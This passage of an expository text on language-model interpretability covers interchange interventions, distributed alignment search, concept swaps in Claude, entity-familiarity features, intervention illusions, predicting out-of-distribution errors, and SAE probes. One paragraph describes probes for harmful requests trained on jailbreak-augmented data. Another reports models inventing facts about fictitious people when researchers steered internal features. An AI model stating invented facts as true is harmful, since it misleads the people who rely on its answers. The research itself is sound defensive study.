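If ablation changes the output, the output depended on that feature on that prompt. Steering shows that a feature can produce an output, though perhaps only at strengths it never reaches without intervention. An interchange uses a value that the feature takes on a real input. It also allows a more specific prediction, because the new output should match the source input's output in one respect and the original output in all others. As in the amplification tests, researchers often repeat an edit with random directions for comparison.

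### Learning which part to exchange

Researchers may have an idea of what a network computes without knowing which direction holds the result. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction from examples. One test case is a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural hypothesis is that the network checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results.

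Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, B). Both pairs are equal, so the answer is "true". In the source input (C, D, E, E), the left pair is unequal. If one copies only the result for the left pair from the source into the base, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will change to "false". To find where the network keeps this result, DAS edits the activation as follows:

ĥ = h + PPᵀ(h_s − h)

The columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1, and with a single column this is the interchange in the table. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts P to minimise

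L = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | x, ĥ)

over N pairs of inputs, where x is the base input and c is the answer that the hypothesis predicts. In the original method, researchers have to search by hand for the right number of directions. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number too.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of new pairs on which the edited network gives the predicted answer. This score needs a baseline because on some pairs the predicted answer is the same as the original one. If this is true of half the pairs, an edit that does nothing scores 50%.

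Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a subspace represents. The 2023 DAS paper reports perfect alignments for equality and for lexical entailment, a relation between the meanings of two words. Further analysis showed that the entailment subspace could be split into parts that represent the identities of the words. The equality subspace did not split this way, so it is better evidence that the network stores the relation itself.

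### Swapping unspoken steps in Claude

Each J-lens vector approximates the average effect of an activation on one output word, so researchers can use these vectors without training anything on the task they want to test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to exchange two words, s and t, by swapping their coordinates:

V = [v_s v_t], c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

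Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the amounts c of the two vectors that together best approximate h, and σ swaps those amounts. Suppose "spider" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (1, 1, 0), and h is (4, 1, 5). Then h contains 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". Swapping them gives (4, 3, 5), and the third coordinate, which is 0 in both vectors, stays the same. Dot products would have given misleading amounts, 4 for "spider" and 5 for "ant", because the two vectors aren't orthogonal.

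Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", its top answer became 6. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model must have used it as an intermediate step.

A swap can also change what the model plans to write. Given a line ending in "night", the model would have finished the couplet with "coming fight", and "fight" already appeared in the lens at the start of the second line. Replacing it with "light" produced "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. In another test, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

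The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same type. The answer that fits the substitute became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the first swap doesn't work by replacing the answer directly, through some "eight" already contained in the "spider" vector. If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

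### How much of a concept matters for the answer

J-lens vectors may be only one of several ways to change an answer. Gurnee and colleagues compared them with the rest of a concept's representation. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about the concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

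The researchers then returned to the test in which the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it. Swapping the J-lens vectors put the substitute among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. Swapping only the J-space parts of the two concepts did so in 59%, and swapping only the remainders did so in 5%. The edits were all the same size. When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainders had no effect. The small effect had apparently come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

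Some of this difference follows from how the lens is built, as with the earlier match between lens rankings and answers. Two-step questions are a harder test because the concept that changes isn't the answer. The researchers built a probe for each intermediate concept from prompts that imply it in different ways. Swapping the probes' J-space parts changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainders worked in 28%, or 6% when the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed. The J-space part therefore accounts for most of the effect here too, but by a smaller margin than in the naming test.

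They also added a concept without removing another. While steering with the J-lens vector for "lightning" on the user's message, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. The model named lightning only when its reply got to identifying the thought. Injections worked in most trials across many concepts. The timing suggests that the vector does more than push a word into whatever the model is writing.

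### One edit, several answers

If the model uses one representation of France for many purposes, a single edit should change its answers to very different questions. Gurnee and colleagues made the same edit in several prompts about France, replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China". According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

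Anthropic argues that the four computations must share a representation, because an edit to one of four separate copies would have changed at most one answer. This is good evidence for a shared format but weaker evidence for a single copy, since the edit covered every token position across a band of layers and could have changed several copies that use the same direction.

The example is also one of the more successful ones. Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap made the predicted answer the model's top output in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. It was more likely to succeed when the original concept was strongly present in the J-space before the edit. For number words, the model may do the computation outside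 the J-space, or its representation of small numbers may not line up with the J-lens vectors.

A successful swap shows that the model uses "France" to choose which facts to give. The facts are probably stored elsewhere, because the same "China" vector leads to a city in one prompt and a currency in another. Later parts of the network must connect the country to the city and the currency.

### The language a model names and the language it writes

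Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Sonnet 4.5's output on two of four tasks. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on the language, continue the passage, or check whether the passage switched languages partway through. After the swap, the model named the language as French, and its answer for a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage.

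The same pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks, so reading the lens alone would have given no reason to expect the swap to matter in only two of them. The language was decodable from this feature in every task, but the model used the feature only to name the language and to answer questions about it.

So no single feature represents all of the model's knowledge that the passage is in Spanish. The model must rely on other information to keep writing in Spanish. That information may well come from the passage itself, because the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens and left the Spanish words unchanged. An edit can therefore fail even though the model has the information, and a successful edit doesn't rule out that the model also keeps it elsewhere.

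A second experiment swapped coordinates at every position. The model read a passage whose lines were all roughly the same length. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, but replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The swap did not affect where the model broke its lines when it continued the passage, but no number words appeared in the lens in that condition, so the swap had little to exchange. This experiment complements the first, in which the feature was present in every task but the edit was not made everywhere.

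Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks depend on the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Performance on trivia questions with free answers fell well below that of the unedited Haiku 4.5. This difference between multiple-choice and free answers resembles the earlier finding that models can often choose the right word from a list when they fail to produce it. Performance on math word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it had less to keep track of internally.

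### Features for familiar names

The Spanish passage contains the evidence for the answer, but to answer a question about a person, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be very little. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

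Each SAE feature's score was the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for features that detect unfamiliarity. Features were scored separately on each of the four types of entity and ranked by their lowest score, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature fired on "Michael Jordan", and the best "unknown" feature fired on "Michael Joordan". The features distinguished *12 Angry Men* from the invented "20 Angry Men" in the same way.

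Steering the chat version of the model with the "unknown" feature raised its refusal rate to almost 100% on questions about unknown entities. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals, so the model seems to use it even without steering. The "known" feature had a weaker effect overall, but steering with it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

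Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism to certain attention heads in the later layers, which carry information from the name to the position where the model answers. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, and steering with the "known" feature increased it. If a name is unfamiliar, attending to it more retrieves no facts, which may be why the model invents something.

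Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude in 2025. According to Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie here's what really happens inside ChatGPT*, Claude invented facts about a fictitious person named Michael Batkin when the researchers activated features for known answers or suppressed the model's "can't answer" circuit.

Recognising a name is different from knowing a fact about the person. By Ferrando and colleagues' definition, a model counts as knowing a player if it gets two attributes right, even if it is wrong about the player's birthplace. Steering can also make an invented name seem familiar to the model without adding any true information about that person. A forecaster who saw the "known" feature active could reasonably predict that the model will answer, but would have much less reason to predict that the answer will be right. This distinction matters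 most for famous subjects, as with the wrong birthplace for Barack Obama.

The features also have little influence on what the model states about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering the features shifted this preference only slightly, although it strongly affected refusals. The researchers found a separate feature for uncertainty in another Gemma model. It activates on text such as news reports that a cause has not been disclosed, and it distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC-ROC of 0.73.

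### Activations the model never produces by itself

An edit can work for reasons unrelated to the model's usual processing. Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by up to 15. The resulting activations may be unlike any the model produces on real text.

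Moderate edits can also move activations outside the region where they normally lie. Suppose a model's activations all lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues also found such departures in real models with each of three methods: steering with average differences, SAE reconstructions and DAS.

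Whether an unusual activation matters depends on the claim. If later layers don't use the unusual part, it can't affect the answer. It is harmful if the edit activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs and happens to give the expected answer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers reduced departures from normal activations without losing accuracy by adding a penalty for them during DAS training. They present this as a first step, since the penalty in that experiment reduces both harmless and harmful departures.

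### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built the harmful case in a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is always x. The first hidden value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input to the output.

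If we run the network on 1 but set the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 to its value for the input 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit leaves the third value unchanged. It produces this output by using the difference in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to raise the second from 0 to 2. The direction therefore only appears to represent the input.

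Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name came first. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name and the percentage of answers that flipped. A reduction of more than 100% means the preference reversed.

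| What the researchers exchanged | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

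In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself. In the residual stream, the direction still worked without that part, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses the direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the inventors of DAS, disputed this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test from the table to the third hidden value of the toy network, which both sides regard as the genuine one. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output changed the edited output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the direction. Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers means the search found nothing, given that the model gets 91.6% of them right without any edit. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in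 preference because several components may share a task, so that no single one can flip the answer.

The reply shows that this test isn't enough to identify an illusion. But the table gives a second reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the test. Exchanging the whole MLP layer moved the preference slightly the wrong way, so a large shift from one direction inside that layer can't be the layer's normal contribution.

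### When a part has more effect than the whole

The learned direction in the residual stream also did more than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), although it was the successful case. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the direction that changes the answer most. For small changes, exchanging a single direction d has the effect

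e(d) ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

and exchanging the whole activation has the effect w·Δ. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction can exceed the whole only if the others push the answer back.

With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), exchanging everything has an effect of 1. Exchanging only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and exchanging only the component perpendicular to that direction has an effect of −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, exchanging everything has no effect, but exchanging only the component along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This case has the form of Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

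DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the direction it learned for a film review's sentiment moved the answer about three times as far as changing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, which removed most of the excess at the last activation before the output across fourteen models. A direction with an inflated score may still be related to the concept, but the extra effect isn't evidence that it is. Researchers can check for inflation by reporting the effect of exchanging the whole activation at the same place.

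### How often edits work through the wrong mechanism

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits are misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden pathways to four pretrained models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After a successful edit, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the success depended on them.

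DAS found these pathways easily. In a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", planted pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range dominated 81–100% of DAS's successes. The distance between an edited activation and its nearest natural neighbour detected these cases worse than chance (AUC-ROC 0.21–0.46), because the misleading edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

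Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They limited each neuron there to the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful edits to unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models seemed to depend on unusual activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for a version of DAS that they had kept away from the directions it would normally find. Hidden pathways may therefore be much less common in practice than the planted ones suggest. However, the test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

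### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS looks only for directions, so it in effect assumes that the network stores variables linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this restriction, one can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. The main conditions are that different inputs lead to different activations at every layer, that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it, and that the network solves the task. A sufficiently powerful map can then identify which input produced an activation, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose an activation that gives the required output. Because the map does the computation, a successful exchange is no evidence of how the network does it.

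Their experiments suggest this is a practical problem too. They tested a hypothesis about how the model tracks the order of two names, using the same kind of task. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The scores come from new test examples, so the maps had learned something that generalises, at least within the task. The theorem is only about whether a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee anyone can learn one from limited data.

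Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This supports the usual restriction to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also supports it, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But the restriction would also make such cases harder to find. Anyone using a more flexible map can at least repeat the search on a network with random weights, a control that researchers also use for probes.

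## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An intervention shows what a model uses on the inputs that researchers have tried. Forecasts are most useful on inputs that nobody has tried, and that is where probes tend to fail. The trivia direction, for example, transferred to birth years but did little better than chance on word problems. Features that the model uses might hold up better, because a model that still solves a task in the same way should still depend on them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea. (Out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from those on which researchers fitted a method.)

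### Five tasks, each altered in two ways

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose tasks for which earlier research had worked out at least part of what the model does.

| Task | What the model has to do | Alterations | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies within a range | New currency symbol; typos | 96% → 91%; 80% |
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that appears only once | Names of Chinese poets; reworded question | 98% → 83%; 71% |
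| RAVEL | Name the country of a city | Template in another language; example cities all from one country | 90% → 86%; 78% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options called "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; a misleading fifth option | 65% → 60%; 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction not to identify passages from Harry Potter | Longer passages; reworded question | 97% → 96%; 92% |

None of the alterations changes the right answer. The misleading option in the exam questions was "The correct answer is A", so the researchers dropped every question whose answer was A. A model with a systematic solution should therefore be unaffected, but accuracy fell with every alteration, by 1 to 27 percentage points, partly because the researchers looked for alterations that cause errors.

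Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, usually 1,024 in total. The researchers used only familiar inputs to fit each method and to choose its layer and other settings. They then scored each method by AUC-ROC on both familiar and altered inputs.

### Counterfactual simulation

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that researchers have already found in the model. In the simplest case, the algorithm is a chain, X → V → Y. In the city task, X is the city, V is its country and Y is the word the model writes. Distributed alignment search locates the part of the activation that holds V by learning which directions to exchange. The rest of the activation is the background B, which includes traces of the template's language and of the example cities.

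If the chain is right, V should lead to the same answer against any background. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of the answer given V alone, by averaging over backgrounds:

P(Y | V) = Σ P(Y | V, B) P(B | V) = E[P(Y | V, B)]

The sum and the average both run over B. The average can use backgrounds from any familiar input, because V and B come from different inputs and so are independent.

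In practice, the researchers run the model on the test input and record V. They then take k familiar inputs that the model answers correctly, replace V in each with the recorded value, and let the model answer again. The algorithm gives an expected answer for each edited run, and the score is the share of runs that produce it:

score = (edited runs that give the expected answer) / k

The researchers don't need to know the right answer to the test input, because they can infer V's value from the model's own answer. A low score suggests that this answer did not come from V in the usual way.

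The price task has two such variables. P is true if the item costs more than the lower bound, Q is true if it costs less than the upper bound, and the answer is "yes" only if both are true. Suppose the test input uses pounds instead of dollars, with a range of £3 to £8 and an item that costs £5.50. The model answers "yes", which implies P and Q are both true.

The check for P uses a familiar input in which the range is $6 to $9 and the item costs $4. Here P is false and Q is true, so the model outputs "no". Copying P from the test input should change this to "yes". A $12 item would not work, because Q would be false and the output would stay "no" whatever the value of P. The check for Q uses a familiar input with a $7 item and a range of $2 to $5, where only Q is false. Copying Q from the test input should again change the output to "yes".

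If the answer changes as expected in nine of ten edited runs, the test input scores 0.9. Another input to which the model also said "yes" might score only 0.4. The forecaster would then judge the first answer more likely to be right. The second could still be right, but the model probably didn't reach it by the two comparisons it makes on familiar inputs.

The real model is slightly more complicated than this. Huang and colleagues located P in layers 8–10 and Q in layers 11–12, and they observed a possible shortcut in which the model seems to answer "no" without checking Q if P is false. After some "no" answers, there may therefore be no meaningful value of Q to copy.

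### Value probing and the cost of each method

Counterfactual simulation needs k extra runs for every test input. Value probing avoids them by training a linear classifier on the part of the activation that holds V. The classifier learns to tell V's possible values apart, such as "first" and "second" for the position of a name, and never sees a grade. The score is the probability of the likeliest value:

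score = max(p₁, …, p_m)

Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 give a score of 0.97, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.55. The reasoning is that if V has no clear value, the model has probably not solved the task in its usual way. A likely weakness is that a linear classifier becomes more confident further from its decision boundary, so an activation unlike any in the training data can still get a high score.

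The methods differ a good deal in what they require. In the table, N is the number of tokens the model generates, K is the number of familiar inputs used for copying, and a pass is one run of the network, which produces one token.

| Method | Training | Wrong answers to learn from | Pairs of inputs for exchanges | Passes per test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | None | No | No | N |
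| Probe trained on grades | Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 to N |
| Counterfactual simulation | Only to locate V | No | Yes | N × K |
| Value probing | Yes | No | Only to locate V | 0.5 N |

On the price task, the researchers used the first 98 tokens of each response. With ten familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation would take 980 passes, compared with 98 for a confidence score. They did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would take too much compute. But the method needs no examples of the model failing, which is an advantage when failures are rare.

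### Scores on altered inputs

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 altered tasks, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table shows six of the ten tasks. "Confidence" is the average log-probability of the first tokens of the response, and the probe reads the last token of the prompt.

| Alteration | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
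|---|---|---|---|---|
| New currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| City template in another language | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Example cities from one country | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

The last-token probe did worst on the name task. It scored 0.822 on familiar inputs, 0.607 when the names were Chinese and 0.444 when the question was reworded. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because it means the probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

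In tests on the city task, confidence scores became worse at predicting the model's errors when the example cities changed. The model saw two example cities from one country and then had to name the country of a city elsewhere. With Vietnamese examples, its accuracy was 89%, and rescaled confidence scores and counterfactual simulation each predicted its errors with an AUC-ROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy dropped to 72%, and the AUC-ROC fell to 0.74 for confidence but stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

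These results combine two changes, a new method and a new place to look. Comparing ordinary probes trained on grades at different places helps separate the two. On Chinese names, a probe on the causal variable scored 0.806, against 0.607 for one on the last token. Averaged over all ten alterations, the two scored 0.78 and 0.71. That whole difference comes from three tasks, because in the other two, the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable is at the last token of the prompt and the two probes are practically the same. On the reworded name question, however, a probe on the background scored 0.749, better than the probe on the causal variable (0.665). Probing the causal variable seems to help, but the new method probably accounts for more of the improvement.

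### Limits of the causal methods

Counterfactual simulation often has no advantage on familiar inputs. For ordinary exam questions, confidence scored 0.810, the last-token probe 0.804, value probing 0.798 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Questions on international law and abstract algebra share little except their format, so the known "algorithm" covers only how the model picks one of the options. The last-token probe also beat counterfactual simulation on familiar price questions (0.955 against 0.907) and Harry Potter passages (0.940 against 0.919). Someone who expects new inputs to resemble the old ones has little reason to use counterfactual simulation, which is the more demanding method.

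Value probing was often worse than the methods it was meant to replace. It scored 0.603 on familiar city questions, the lowest of any method tested. It did better on prices with typos (0.870) and reworded name questions (0.805), but a user could not predict from the results which tasks suit it.

The causal methods also require someone to propose an algorithm. Huang and colleagues reply that partial knowledge of the algorithm can be enough, as it was for exam questions with the misleading option, and that automated tools may eventually propose algorithms instead. But the best results also depended on a rule for extracting the answer from the response. For the new currency symbol, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 with such a rule and 0.624 without it, no better than confidence.

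Even a variable that passes the intervention test can be a poor predictor. In general, the more accurately an exchange reproduced the algorithm's expected answers, the better the variable predicted correctness. This relationship disappeared near 100% accuracy, and some early-layer variables had strong causal effects but predicted errors on altered inputs poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might always represent an item's price correctly and make errors only when comparing the price with the range.

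Counterfactual simulation can also give a wrong answer a high score. Suppose the model places a Surinamese city in Guyana and answers "Guyana". Copying V into other inputs would make the model answer "Guyana" there as well. This would match the researchers' prediction, which is based on the model's own answer, so the score would be high. Similar errors misled probes, such as the associated answer "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. The high scores on the city task suggest that such errors were uncommon there, but they may be more common for questions with a popular wrong answer.

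Two aspects of the comparison make the results harder to apply. No baseline made predictions from the text alone, so some of the success on city questions could come from how well known the cities are. Errors are also much rarer in practice than in the balanced test sets. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model was right 96% of the time, so even a good detector could be wrong about most of the answers it flags.

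### Using one version of a task to predict another

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, avoid the need for a known algorithm. They only have to know which version of a task the model does well. They gave 13 models sums such as "44 + 22 =" in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

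For each model, the researchers estimated how much every MLP neuron contributed to its answers to the digit sums, and called the top 1% of neurons the numeric circuit. They then measured how much this circuit contributed to the model's answer to each sum written in words. The circuit tended to contribute more when the answer was right, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. In Llama 3.1 8B, this measure predicted correctness at least as well as two probes trained on graded digit sums, even though it used no grades.

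A much simpler measure did as well or better. The entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is high when the model is undecided, accounted for 11.9% of the variance in correctness in English, against 11.0% for the circuit. In Spanish the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. The circuit did add information that entropy lacked. de Varda and colleagues also found that it predicts failure better than success. If it contributed little, the answer was almost always wrong, and if it contributed a lot, the answer could go either way. (In Italian, where the typical model gets 93% of the sums wrong, failure is a safe forecast anyway.)

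*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harder test, a competition using olympiad problems. Entrants get a problem, a model that solves it and a type of alteration, and have to predict whether the model will also solve versions altered in that way. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the organisers' trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last input token reached 58% and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its reasoning reached 69%. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points respectively, so the probe may be barely better than guessing. As in arithmetic, interpretability methods need to beat predictions based on the model's uncertainty.

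### Patterns that predict a rule without carrying it out

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can be reliable signals of its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that fit two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing as opening brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it opens. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the models could reach near-perfect accuracy with either one. A string such as "))((" distinguishes the rules because it satisfies only the counting rule.

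Li and colleagues examined the models' attention only on familiar strings. Some models had attention heads that distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and these models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But when the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some kinds had made models less likely to follow the rule. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. Attention patterns again predicted which rule a model followed, but disabling the heads did not change its behaviour on new sentences.

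So a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it, because it tends to develop alongside a mechanism that does. This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' results less than it may seem to. Li and colleagues compared many models trained on the same task, and a by-product of training can distinguish one model from another. Huang and colleagues compared inputs to a single model, where a by-product has more opportunity to vary independently of the mechanism. The bracket experiment also suggests a risk for both approaches, which is that a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar inputs can determine the output on new ones. Some one-layer models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have been following this rule on familiar strings, because it would have got half the invalid ones wrong.

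### SAE features against plain probes

SAE features may also make forecasts more robust. A classifier restricted to a few features, each representing one concept, should be less able than a plain probe to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128 features, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. For a fair comparison, they selected the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might, both with and without SAE probes among the options. Including SAE probes slightly lowered the final score. SAE probes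 also didn't help on average when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations when some training labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight tasks with changed inputs, for example by translating prompts, altering names, or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on 300 changed examples per task. Logistic regression generalised better overall.

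A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC-ROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French versions of the prompts. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The label is correct for English text, so no test on English text would have revealed that it fails on French.

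An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used one dataset and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they tried the earlier study's approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat plain probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the plain probes a good way to combine tokens, which indicates that much of the apparent advantage came from using more of the prompt.

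Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar negative results in 2025 for a task with more practical importance, detecting harmful user requests. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using 4,046 examples, some with jailbreaks added and others with instructions that made a harmful-looking text innocuous, such as a request to count its words. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocuous instructions.

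A plain linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features could fit it and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the familiar kind, but they did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

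Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to SAEs, because the researchers had used SAE features to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. If the researchers hadn't discovered this, the plain probe might have learned the same shortcut and generalised worse. The plain probe also already scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could not have meaningfully beaten it.

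### What went wrong with the SAE probes

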